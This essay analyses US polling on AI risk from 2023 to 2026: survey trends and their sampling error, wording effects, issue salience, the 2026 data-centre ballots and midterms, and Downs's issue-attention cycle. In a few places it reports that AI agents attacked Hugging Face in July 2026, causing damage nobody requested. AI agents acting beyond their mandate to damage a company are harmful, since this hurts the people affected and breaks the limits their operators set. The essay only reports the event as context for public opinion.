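The comparison with June 2023 is a good test of the claim that concern waned, because Rethink ran that survey just after the extinction statement, when searches for "AI extinction" had peaked. Worry was modestly higher in the summer of 2024, whereas it should have been lower if it had fallen along with attention. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* reports that worry rose again, but only marginally, by the next round between February and April 2025. More than half of the roughly 5,600 adults in that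 round still worried only a little bit or not at all.

### A worked example: who names AI as a cause of extinction

Two polls will differ a little even if nobody changes their mind, because each samples only part of the population. The size of that chance difference is easy to calculate. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* is a useful example because the samples are small and the claimed rise is large.

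The Observatory, which campaigns to make existential risk better known, asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI, so it can't prompt that answer. The Observatory counted people as aware of the risk if they named AI, robots or computers, but not if they wrote only "technology". About 300 people took part each time. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

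The standard error of a change is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. For two shares p₁ and p₂ from samples of n people each, it is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For the rise from 15% to 24%, the standard error is √[(0.15 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.76)/300], or about 0.032, which is 3.2 percentage points. The nine-point rise is 2.8 times as large. Researchers conventionally take a difference seriously if it is more than about twice its standard error, because chance alone produces one that large less than one time in twenty.

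| Change | Rise in points | Standard error in points | Rise divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 12% (Dec 2022 to Apr 2023) | 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 12% to 15% (Apr 2023 to Apr 2024) | 3 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 15% to 24% (Apr 2024 to Dec 2025) | 9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 24% to 34% (Dec 2025 to Aug 2026) | 10 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The increase between April 2023 and April 2024, when alarm supposedly faded, could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from a fall of about two points to a rise of about eight. The two later increases probably aren't chance, and the first is borderline. The surveys could also have missed a short peak. The April 2023 survey came before the extinction statement, so the share could have jumped to 25% in June 2023 and dropped again by the following spring.

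The Observatory's headline also claims that "the curve is steepening". The share grew by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. The difference is 0.8 points a month, but its standard error is nearly 0.6, so the apparent acceleration could be chance. The post calls its claim of acceleration speculative.

This arithmetic doesn't account for how the participants were recruited. They were volunteers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. The formula assumes something close to a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of being chosen. People who sign up for online surveys may hear about AI sooner than other people, and the mix of people on the site may have changed between 2022 and 2026. The headline's "34% of the US public" is therefore too strong. The author writes that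 the 34% is not "a very meaningful number" by itself and puts more trust in the rise, which is reasonable as long as Prolific kept attracting the same sort of people.

### Did worry about losing control halve?

The steepest claimed decline comes from a post on an online forum. According to the post, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If this were true, it would be strong evidence that public pressure to regulate AI has faded.

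Seismic surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in a single round in June 2025. One round can't show a fall over two years, so the earlier figure would have to come from another pollster. The press release for the survey, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), reports no decline in concern about losing control. The 67% in the release is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI.

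In their later preprint, Trippenbach and colleagues claim nearly the opposite, that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. They cite Seismic's survey and a British government publication from 2023. This doesn't establish a trend either, because it combines different surveys from different countries. The 60% in Seismic's press release refers to a different concern, that AI will replace human relationships. Seismic's work therefore provides no visible support for the forum post's claim that concern collapsed, and only weak support for the preprint's claim that it held steady.

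A change in the answer scale could easily produce a drop as large as the one in the forum post. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* surveyed 1,509 Americans in July and August 2025 and found that 85% were at least somewhat concerned about loss of human oversight, 58% were very or extremely concerned, and 31% were extremely concerned. Someone who compared one pollster's "at least somewhat" figure with another's "extremely" figure could report a steep fall in concern even if opinion had stayed the same.

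The same month, Reuters and Ipsos polled over 4,400 Americans, according to Futurism. Entrepreneur's *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* reported that 67% of respondents were concerned that AI would have uncontrollable consequences. This result casts doubt on the idea that only about a third of the public still worried about control in 2025, but it covers one country and can't rule out an earlier fall from a higher level.

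Trippenbach's team also mention polls that suggest falling concern about AI's harms or growing cautious optimism, but they give no figures. They see no strong evidence that worry about existential risk had grown by late 2025. Some groups may well have become less concerned in 2024, as people aged 50 to 64 did in Pew's surveys, but evidence of a fall across the whole American public is much harder to find.

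### The polls of 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. When asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% said too little and 8% said too much, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said too little.

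People's expectations about AI explain only part of this, since some people evidently support regulation without much fear of the technology. Among those who thought AI's effect on the country would be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little. Among those who expected a very positive effect, 43% agreed, although that group had only about 90 people.

People can also support regulation without much trust in the regulator. Dreksler and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, most Americans (63%) and Britons (66%) thought government regulators understood emerging technologies too poorly to regulate them effectively. In September that year, 60% of Britons said their government was doing too little to regulate AI, and only 3% said it was doing too much. The British answers resemble Annenberg's American ones, but the surveys covered different countries and years, so comparing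 them can't show whether support rose or fell.

Several pollsters asked about AI again in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Associated Press-NORC Center (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published on 8 October, reported that 64% of them thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Majorities in both parties said too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

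The AP-NORC result is 15 points higher than the Sentience Institute's in 2023, when 49% said that AI development was too fast, but most of that difference comes from how the two surveys recorded uncertainty. In the 2023 survey, 19% said they were uncertain, while hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll fell outside the three main answers. Excluding uncertain respondents, 60% said too fast in 2023 and 66% in 2026. Different samples or wording could account for the remaining difference.

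Reuters/Ipsos found that 61% of Americans were concerned about how much electricity AI needs in August 2025, and that 77% worried about electricity prices in September 2026. These results also don't show a trend in concern about AI, because the polls asked different questions and someone can worry about their electricity bill without blaming AI for it.

In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, Americans chose among four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. On another question, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own, even though agents had attacked a real company two months earlier.

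Quinnipiac also asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% said more harm, which Quinnipiac describes as "little changed". Pollsters asked few other questions both before and after the events of the summer. Coxon's post and the attack on Hugging Face seem to have barely affected the answers to this one. They may still have changed what people think about extinction or regulation, because neither is a day-to-day matter. Pew's latest survey can't show whether they did, because it ended two weeks before the attack.

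### How the wording changes the answer

Support for regulating AI ranges from just over half to about nine in ten, depending on the question. Some of that range comes from people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. In 2023, 71% of the Sentience Institute's respondents supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the institute asked about opposition instead. The two figures add up to 108%, so reversing the question changed at least 8% of the answers.

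Leaving out a middle answer has a larger effect. The July 2023 YouGov poll was by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants government to guard against catastrophic risks from AI. Of its 1,001 respondents, 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up, Axios reported. The Sentience Institute's survey that year allowed people to say that the pace was fine, and 30% did, while 49% said it was too fast. Many of those who chose slowing down in AIPI's poll may therefore have had no complaint about the current speed. In a more detailed version of AIPI's question, 15% preferred speeding up.

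Leaving out a middle answer doesn't always favor one side. AIPI also found that 62% of voters were concerned about AI and 21% were excited. Ten days later, Pew Research Center started its summer 2023 survey, which offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer. 36% of adults chose it, while 52% were concerned and 10% were excited. AIPI's figures were higher for both concern (by 10 points) and excitement (by 11 points), so the gap between the two was about the same in both polls, at 41 points for AIPI and 42 for Pew.

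Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports a similar pair of results from a single pollster. When Civiqs asked Americans whether AI is generally a good or a bad thing, 35% said good, but when it asked about AI's impact on the world, only 18% said positive. A campaigner or lobbyist could give a different impression of public opinion depending on which number they quoted, even though both are accurate.

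A pollster can also describe one option so favorably that few people would reject it. In June 2024, AIPI presented 1,481 voters with four approaches to governing AI, ranging from pausing the technology to leaving companies free to develop it. According to AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80% preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models, with a government board to certify each new model before release. The description mentioned preventing bioweapons and cyberattacks, so it's hard to know how many respondents supported the certification board itself rather than just those goals.

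AIPI also reports that 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Since 80% and 24% add up to more than 100%, some voters must have endorsed more than one of the four approaches, so the 80% doesn't mean that four in five chose this policy over all the others. AIPI gives a margin of error of five points, about twice what a simple random sample of that size would have, probably because it had to weight the answers heavily to make them representative.

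AIPI says it was set up to "gauge and shape public opinion" on AI and to press lawmakers to act. That is a reason to discount its results but not to dismiss them, because university pollsters with no such mission get equally high numbers when they ask similar questions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails. Support was 65% in the Annenberg poll, which let people say that existing regulation was about right.

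Over 70% of Americans also supported government regulation of AI in a 2026 survey commissioned by Anthropic, an AI company, according to LeoDex's *64% of Americans Fear AI Job Loss, Only 15% Trust AI Companies*. Anthropic's views aren't the complete opposite of AIPI's, since Anthropic's chief executive signed the extinction statement. Still, a poll's wording seems to matter more than its sponsor. Sponsors probably mainly influence which questions the pollster asks and which answers reach the headline.

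Questions about support also rarely involve a trade-off. The Quinnipiac question does mention slower AI development, but many respondents wanted that anyway. A harder test is to make people choose between worries. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last.

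This method only ranks the messages against one another, so the extinction messages may still have persuaded some people despite coming last. A person can be very concerned about human survival, as 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were, and still choose to sign a petition about children first. Neither kind of poll measures how many of these people would base their vote on the issue of AI.

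## Salience: when opinion becomes pressure on politicians

In September 2026, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That figure doesn't show how many votes a member of Congress would lose by opposing such standards. There may be hardly any people who would change their vote over the issue, even if nearly everyone agrees with the policy.

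### How many votes turn on the issue

Imagine a district with 200,000 voters, whose representative has to vote on an AI safety bill. In the district, 70% of voters support the bill, 20% oppose it and 10% have no view. Most supporters care more about other things, and only 1% of them would pick a candidate because of it. The opponents are fewer but more committed, perhaps because some work for companies that the bill would regulate, and 5% of them would. Let s and o be the shares of voters who support and oppose the bill, and a and b the shares of each group whose vote depends on it. Backing the bill then brings the representative a net gain of

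200,000 × (s × a − o × b) votes.

| Invented district | Supporters | Supporters whose vote depends on it | Votes won | Votes lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 1% | 1,400 | 2,000 | −600 |
| More support | 80% | 1% | 1,600 | 2,000 | −400 |
| More salience | 70% | 3% | 4,200 | 2,000 | +2,200 |

At the starting point, she loses votes by siding with a large majority. Winning over every undecided voter would bring her only 200 more votes. If the share of supporters who would choose a candidate based on the issue rises from 1% to 3%, she gains 2,800 votes, even though nobody has changed their mind about the bill. Someone who cares a lot about AI but would never vote for another party does not affect this calculation. A representative who won her last election by 40,000 votes can ignore both groups.

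Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2016 article by the political scientist Jason Barabas as evidence that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public doesn't rank highly. They infer that without mass mobilisation, American AI policy will favour the industry, because the technology lobby is strong and the Trump administration sympathises with it.

They also cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with policy changes since 1945, as evidence that campaigns can work. I think this supports the point about elites better than the case for mobilising the public, since an organised group can often get its way without most voters noticing. If AI had low salience in 2023 too, there was little public pressure to lose, which would weaken the claim that it faded.

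### Four ways to ask

The oldest way to measure salience is to ask people to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words, so nobody picks AI just because it is on a list. But each person usually gives one answer, so an issue that half the country ranks fifth can score zero. The result also depends on how the pollster sorts the answers. Someone afraid of losing their job to a chatbot may say "unemployment", and the pollster will count that as a worry about the economy.

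Other pollsters read out a list and ask for the top issue or the top three. The answers are easier to count, but AI can't appear in the results unless the pollster put it on the list. A third method is to ask about each issue separately, for example whether it is very important. People don't have to choose between issues, so many issues get high scores. Exit pollsters, who interview people around the time they vote, often ask how much an issue mattered to their vote. Voters can name as many major factors as they like, and some may name one they thought of only when asked.

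In autumn 2026, polls gave very different measures of how much data centres mattered to voters, depending on the method used. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days before the election, 42% of registered voters said that limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the exit poll.

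| What the pollster measured | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single most important issue facing the country | Reason, citing NBC News | 3% said AI data centres |
| Importance of limiting data-centre construction | *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* | 42% said very important or most important |
| Weight of data centres in the person's vote | CBS News | Over half said a major factor |

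These numbers are consistent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of registered voters said the cost of living was the top issue for their vote, 26% said democratic norms and 13% said immigration. That leaves 13% for every other subject, so most of the people who called data centres very important must have chosen a different top issue. In the same poll, 38% said it was very important or most important to keep transgender girls and women out of women's sports. An issue can therefore score about 40% on this kind of question even if few people put it first.

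### Where AI ranked

Few issue rankings from 2023 and 2024 include AI, so it is hard to say whether AI fell in the rankings after the alarm of 2023. It doesn't seem to have ranked high to begin with. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in which the risks of AI already had relatively low salience.

The Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025 is the main evidence from the period between the two waves of attention. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. But when asked about AI's effect on jobs, 57% were concerned. Trippenbach's team conclude that most people see AI as one of several forces making their lives more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. If that's right, a ranking understates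 how much people care about AI, but a politician who wants to please them can talk about wages without mentioning AI.

AI still wasn't among American voters' top issues in 2026. In a July survey of 1,100 likely voters, reported in Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), the top issues were threats to democracy (28%), the economy (27%), immigration (16%) and healthcare (13%), which leaves 16% for all other answers. The share naming the economy had dropped by 11 points in a month, so a single ranking is a poor guide to the long run. In an AP-NORC survey just before the midterm elections, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

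New Zealand also voted in the autumn of 2026. Ipsos asked 1,008 New Zealanders in October for their three biggest concerns, and 64% chose inflation and the cost of living. The Otago Daily Times' *Labour leads National on all top five voter concerns* lists the ten most common answers, and AI isn't among them. Education was tenth with 8%, so at most 8% chose AI as one of their three.

### Seismic's message test

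If AI alone doesn't move votes, campaigners can try to connect it to an issue that does. To find out which connection works best, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote and tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Jobs ranked first and existential risk last.

Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, so their order is probably not due to chance in sampling. Existential risk came fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the description of it as the weakest theme "across all demographics" in the abstract of the preprint by Trippenbach and colleagues is too strong.

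The number of messages is a bigger weakness than the number of people. Each theme had only three one-sentence messages, so it's difficult to tell whether a theme did badly because of its subject or because of a particular sentence. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's result. Without it, people picked the other two as most compelling about as often as least compelling. The existential risk messages may have had a similar problem.

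The result for jobs may also matter less politically than it appears to. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. In the invented district, such people would add to the number of supporters but would not much raise the share who vote on the issue.

Trippenbach and colleagues advocate the strategy that did best in their test, and they present the test as validating an argument they had already made from psychology and earlier polls. They also chose the themes and messages. This doesn't make the result wrong, and they acknowledge testing only a few messages, but a repeat by someone who expected extinction messages to do well would be more convincing.

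### Can psychology explain why extinction came last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid or reject the message. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, which would make rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. The third is the self-reference effect, which is that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these effects applies to AI.

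Their own examples don't fit the argument about death well. The stories that drew by far the most searches in their data were about teenagers who killed themselves, and few subjects remind a parent of death more strongly. They also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They attribute this to viewers' familiarity with the pictures of Hiroshima and to the fact that many had lived through the Second World War. They may well be right, but then the obstacle is the lack of a precedent rather than the mention of death.

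In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of participants who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction more than doubled between April 2024 and August 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest in a footnote that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message of existential risk. Fixed traits could explain why concern started low but not why it rose, because people were presumably no less afraid of death in 2026 than in 2024, and no better at understanding exponential growth.

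The lack of a precedent fits better, because it can change. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave people a real case of AI agents doing damage nobody had asked for. But the Observatory's figure had already risen clearly by December 2025. The best-known warnings of that year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were the kind Trippenbach's team expected most people to dismiss. No data connect the rise to either one, so this is only a reason to doubt the explanation.

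Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly reply that people can be concerned about AI without being moved to act. Their advice to start with harms close to home also held up better in 2026 than their psychological claims did. The AI issue that got Americans to vote was proposed data centres near their homes.

### The midterms of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, dozens of American communities voted on local limits to data centres, and nearly all of the measures passed, though counts differ slightly. Reason counts 41 local initiatives and reports that opponents of data centres won all but two, while NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) counts 40 approvals out of 41, but that total includes a Kansas measure about battery storage.

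The same day, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also won the long-Republican governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states with many data centres. All three winners had taken a hard line against the centres, the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

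The strongest evidence so far of real public pressure over AI is an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that "AI and data centers" had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues rely on this poll when they write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. According to NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters in the poll also expected AI to do society more harm than good.

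The wording of the poll question matters a great deal, and published accounts of it differ. Lau and colleagues describe a question about AI and data centres, while Reason and CBS News describe one about AI data centres. All three accounts probably refer to the same question, because NBC, CBS and four other news organisations had planned to share a single 2026 survey, the Voter Poll by the research company SSRS, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*. The networks' reports therefore don't independently confirm one another.

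If the question was about AI data centres, someone who worried about the local water supply and had never thought about AI models could truthfully have called them a major factor. If it was about AI and data centres, it was double-barrelled, meaning that it joined two subjects in one item, so the answers don't show which one a voter had in mind. Neither wording supports a mandate to regulate frontier models. Someone who wanted more data centres could also have called them a major factor, although most voters opposed having one nearby.

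Sampling error is a minor problem compared with the ambiguity of the question. The Associated Press's version of the survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), but a large sample doesn't clarify what respondents meant by their answers.

### Why people opposed data centres

An August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in Talking Points Memo, found that 65% opposed building a data centre in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, people most often cited harm to the environment (28%), followed by quality of life, such as noise (15%), broad distrust of AI and its industry (13%), and higher utility bills (10%).

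So distrust of AI was a small part of the opposition. This fits CBS News's finding that voters' views of data centres were connected to their views of AI, since two attitudes can go together without one causing the other. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, says voters mainly feared higher electricity prices. The low figure for utility bills counts against that, but people often leave things out when they answer in their own words, and most Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll had worried about electricity prices.

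The reasons matter because they determine what would satisfy these voters. A zoning rule or a cheaper electricity tariff could deal with noise and bills without restricting AI models. Only the people who distrust AI itself have much reason to ask for safety tests. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to laws that also guard against catastrophe, but they warn that it could produce only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. A ban on data centres within one town would be another example.

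### Did the issue change votes?

The Democrats would probably have done well even if data centres had not been an issue. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump, and reported that voters who thought the economy was bad backed the Democrats. Most voters also thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll before the election, 48% of those voting described their ballot as a vote against Trump and 25% as a vote for him. The swing was large, and many candidates who campaigned on other issues won alongside those who campaigned against data centres.

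The August survey offers more direct evidence. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but it's still only a correlation. Trump praised data centres loudly that year, so a Republican who had become fed up with him over prices or Iran may have turned against data centres as well. Controlling for party wouldn't remove this effect, because that person would still count as a Republican in the survey.

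Most Republican voters in the CBS News exit poll opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Like the committed partisans in the invented district, they added to the majority against data centres without losing their party many votes. Climate Power, an advocacy group, publicised another exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But that advantage could come from people who were going to vote for Democrats anyway.

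The evidence from advertising points the other way. Reason concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Campaign staff from both parties had also told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Reason argues that nearly all candidates had turned against data centres by then, so a Democrat couldn't stand out by opposing them. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message, which would make it look less effective than it was.

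I find Reason's explanation plausible, because many Republican candidates did distance themselves from unrestricted construction as the election approached. But it leaves very little evidence that data centres won votes. It describes a different kind of influence, in which every candidate could adopt the popular position in advance, so that the issue moves no votes between them but voters still get what they wanted. Public pressure works because politicians fear they could lose an election over data centres, even if they never have.

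Many politicians and lobbyists did read the result as a warning. Most of those quoted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) had wanted it to be one, including Democrats who planned to investigate technology companies and founders of groups that campaign for regulation. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, is a better witness because the conclusion didn't suit her side. She said the party's message on AI had turned voters off, and that the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

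The local ballots are stronger evidence than any of these readings, because voters decided a single question with no candidate or party attached. Opposition to data centres was strong enough to decide policy in those places, but we can't infer how the rest of the country would have voted, since campaigners tend to get such measures onto the ballot where people are already angry. None of these local votes was about how companies should test or control their models.

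Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator re-elected in Georgia, said in his election-night victory speech that technology titans were building bunkers while warning that their AI could wipe out humanity, NDTV Profit reported. He spoke after the polls had closed, so the speech can't explain why he won, but Ossoff, a possible presidential candidate, evidently thought the line wouldn't hurt him.

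## Models of why concern rises and falls

By the end of 2026, American interest in AI risk had risen, fallen and risen again. Political scientists and sociologists have studied similar rises and falls for half a century, mostly on issues such as pollution, poverty and government spending. They disagree about why people lose interest, and some of their models explain changes in law better than changes in public opinion.

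### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

The best-known model comes from Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*. He argued that American attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and unsolved. He also thought that public alarm about most crises followed a regular cycle more than it followed real conditions. He divided the cycle into five stages, which a blog post called *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length.

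1. **Pre-problem.** Something is badly wrong and some experts are alarmed, but few other people pay attention. Conditions are usually worse now than when the public finally notices.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, or something else, alert the public. People are frightened and also confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People gradually learn that a solution would take a lot of money and real sacrifices. They also learn that the problem is partly a by-product of things that millions of people enjoy, as smog is of driving.
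4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually entering its second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

The last stage differs from the first because the agencies and programmes founded at the peak almost always survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was founded for the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s and still ran programmes after the public had lost interest. So a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one that nobody has discovered yet.

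Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle, and that these generally meet three conditions to some degree. First, a minority, usually under 15% of the population, suffers much more from the problem than most people do. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering greatly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is. For example, Americans paid attention to the causes of urban riots while television showed riots every night, and lost interest when the riots or the broadcasts stopped.

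### What happened to the environment

Downs based the model on public concern about pollution, which had grown very fast. In 1965 Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should give the most attention. Only 17% chose air and water pollution, which ranked ninth. In late April 1970, days after the first Earth Day, 53% chose it and only crime ranked higher, according to *Environment an enduring concern*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future. Pollution hadn't suddenly become worse. Some kinds were increasing in the late 1960s, but others were decreasing because cities had banned garbage burning and coal was going out of use for heating.

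Concern about pollution grew in the 1970s even as the issue became less salient. After 1970, pollution dropped sharply in Harris polls that asked people to name the two or three biggest problems they faced. But when Harris asked directly about air pollution, the share who called it very serious rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in late 1976. For water pollution, the share rose from 40% to 67%. Both increases came even though nearly six in ten people believed that the country was making progress.

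These polls fit the fourth stage but not Downs's explanation for it, that people lose interest once they learn what clean air would cost them. People became more willing to pay, with the share who preferred higher prices and taxes to more pollution rising from 60% in 1975 to 68% in 1977. Support was weaker when jobs were at stake, with 42% putting industrial expansion and jobs first, 29% choosing to cut pollution, and 18% saying both mattered.

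Resources for the Future offered a different explanation. It said that the energy crisis, unemployment and inflation had displaced pollution among people's concerns, and that the news had barely featured the environment since 1972. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows, however, recalled in an April 1995 column that the hype lasted almost a decade after Earth Day. By then she had twice watched the press go through a cycle in which reporters exaggerate a danger, find some doubters, advise the believers on how to save their movement or pronounce it dead, and then drop the subject until it seems new again. Tyler Cowen's May 2024 announcement that the AI safety movement had died resembles the third stage of this cycle.

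According to Power Line, a conservative blog, Downs expected the environmental cycle to last longer than most. His own conditions support that expectation, since dirty air affects nearly everyone in a city, not just a minority.

Downs's claim that institutions outlast the peak has more systematic support. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) coded 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, including the founding, closure and replacement of agencies. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where the data allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it.

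That average is less reliable than it looks. Peters and Hogwood name five areas in which activity was markedly higher afterwards, but their own table puts the peak for one of them, education, in the 1970s, the last decade they covered. They leave out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and showed no such rise. They also admit that a reorganisation can change the organisation chart without changing what anyone does. For the environment, they counted 11 changes in the 1960s and 22 from 1970 to mid-1982, so the government did most of its environmental reorganising while pollution was disappearing from the lists of biggest problems.

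Peters and Hogwood also noted that Downs's third stage doesn't make clear whether people realise the cost before or after the government acts. The difference matters because an agency doesn't close by itself when interest declines. AI regulation has examples of both. In California, opponents argued about the cost of SB 1047 before it could become law, and the governor vetoed it. In the European Union, the lead author of the AI Act came to regret how broad it was after it had become law.

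### Dating the stages for AI

Downs's stages can be matched to the years from 2022 to 2025, but only loosely.

| Stage | Rough dates for AI | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Until November 2022 | Some researchers were alarmed and most people weren't | AI became more capable afterwards, so conditions weren't at their worst |
| Alarmed discovery | March to November 2023 | The pause letter, the extinction statement, the Bletchley summit | Most people had little confidence in regulators |
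| Realising the cost | 2024 | Politicians worried about burdens on developers and about China | No poll shows the public changing its mind about costs |
| Decline of interest | From June 2023 | Searches for "AI extinction" fell | The fall began before the previous stage |
| Post-problem | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Brief revivals after the suicide stories, and surviving public bodies such as Britain's AI Safety Institute | American concern stayed near its 2023 level |

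The most serious problem with applying Downs's model to AI is the order of events. Searches for "AI extinction" had faded by the autumn of 2023, and the best-known arguments about what safety rules would cost came the following year, so those arguments can't have caused the decline. People may well have got bored, which is one of Downs's three reactions, but he thought boredom set in as people learned how hard and costly a solution would be.

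The euphoria of the second stage was also mostly missing. Governments expressed confidence at Bletchley, but most Americans and Britons already doubted that regulators understood new technology well enough to regulate it. A public that never expected a quick solution had less reason to be disappointed, which may be why its concern lasted.

### Does 2026 refute Downs?

A second wave of concern isn't enough to refute Downs, who wrote that old problems can recapture interest now and then, or attach themselves to a newer problem that dominates the news. The anger about data centres, which began with electricity, noise and land, looks a lot like the second case.

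He describes the fifth stage as one of lesser attention, so a revival bigger than the original wave would be harder for him to explain. There are signs of such a revival in the Existential Risk Observatory's small surveys, where far more Americans named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction in 2026 than in 2023. But those surveys measure what comes to mind, not how much people read or search about AI, and no published count of news stories or searches covers both waves.

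One could also make the model fit by moving the dates. Perhaps 2023 was still in the pre-problem stage, when experts were alarmed but almost nobody else was, and the real discovery came in 2026. Downs lets the length of each stage vary, so his account allows this. But this flexibility makes the model almost impossible to refute, because a quiet year could count as the fourth stage if interest stayed low or the first if it came back.

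AI may no longer meet Downs's conditions. In 2023, nobody was yet suffering the harm that the extinction statement warned about. By 2026, most Americans worried about electricity prices, and most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. If AI were raising most people's bills or threatening most people's work, the sufferers would no longer be a small minority, and Downs's model would not predict that interest would fade.

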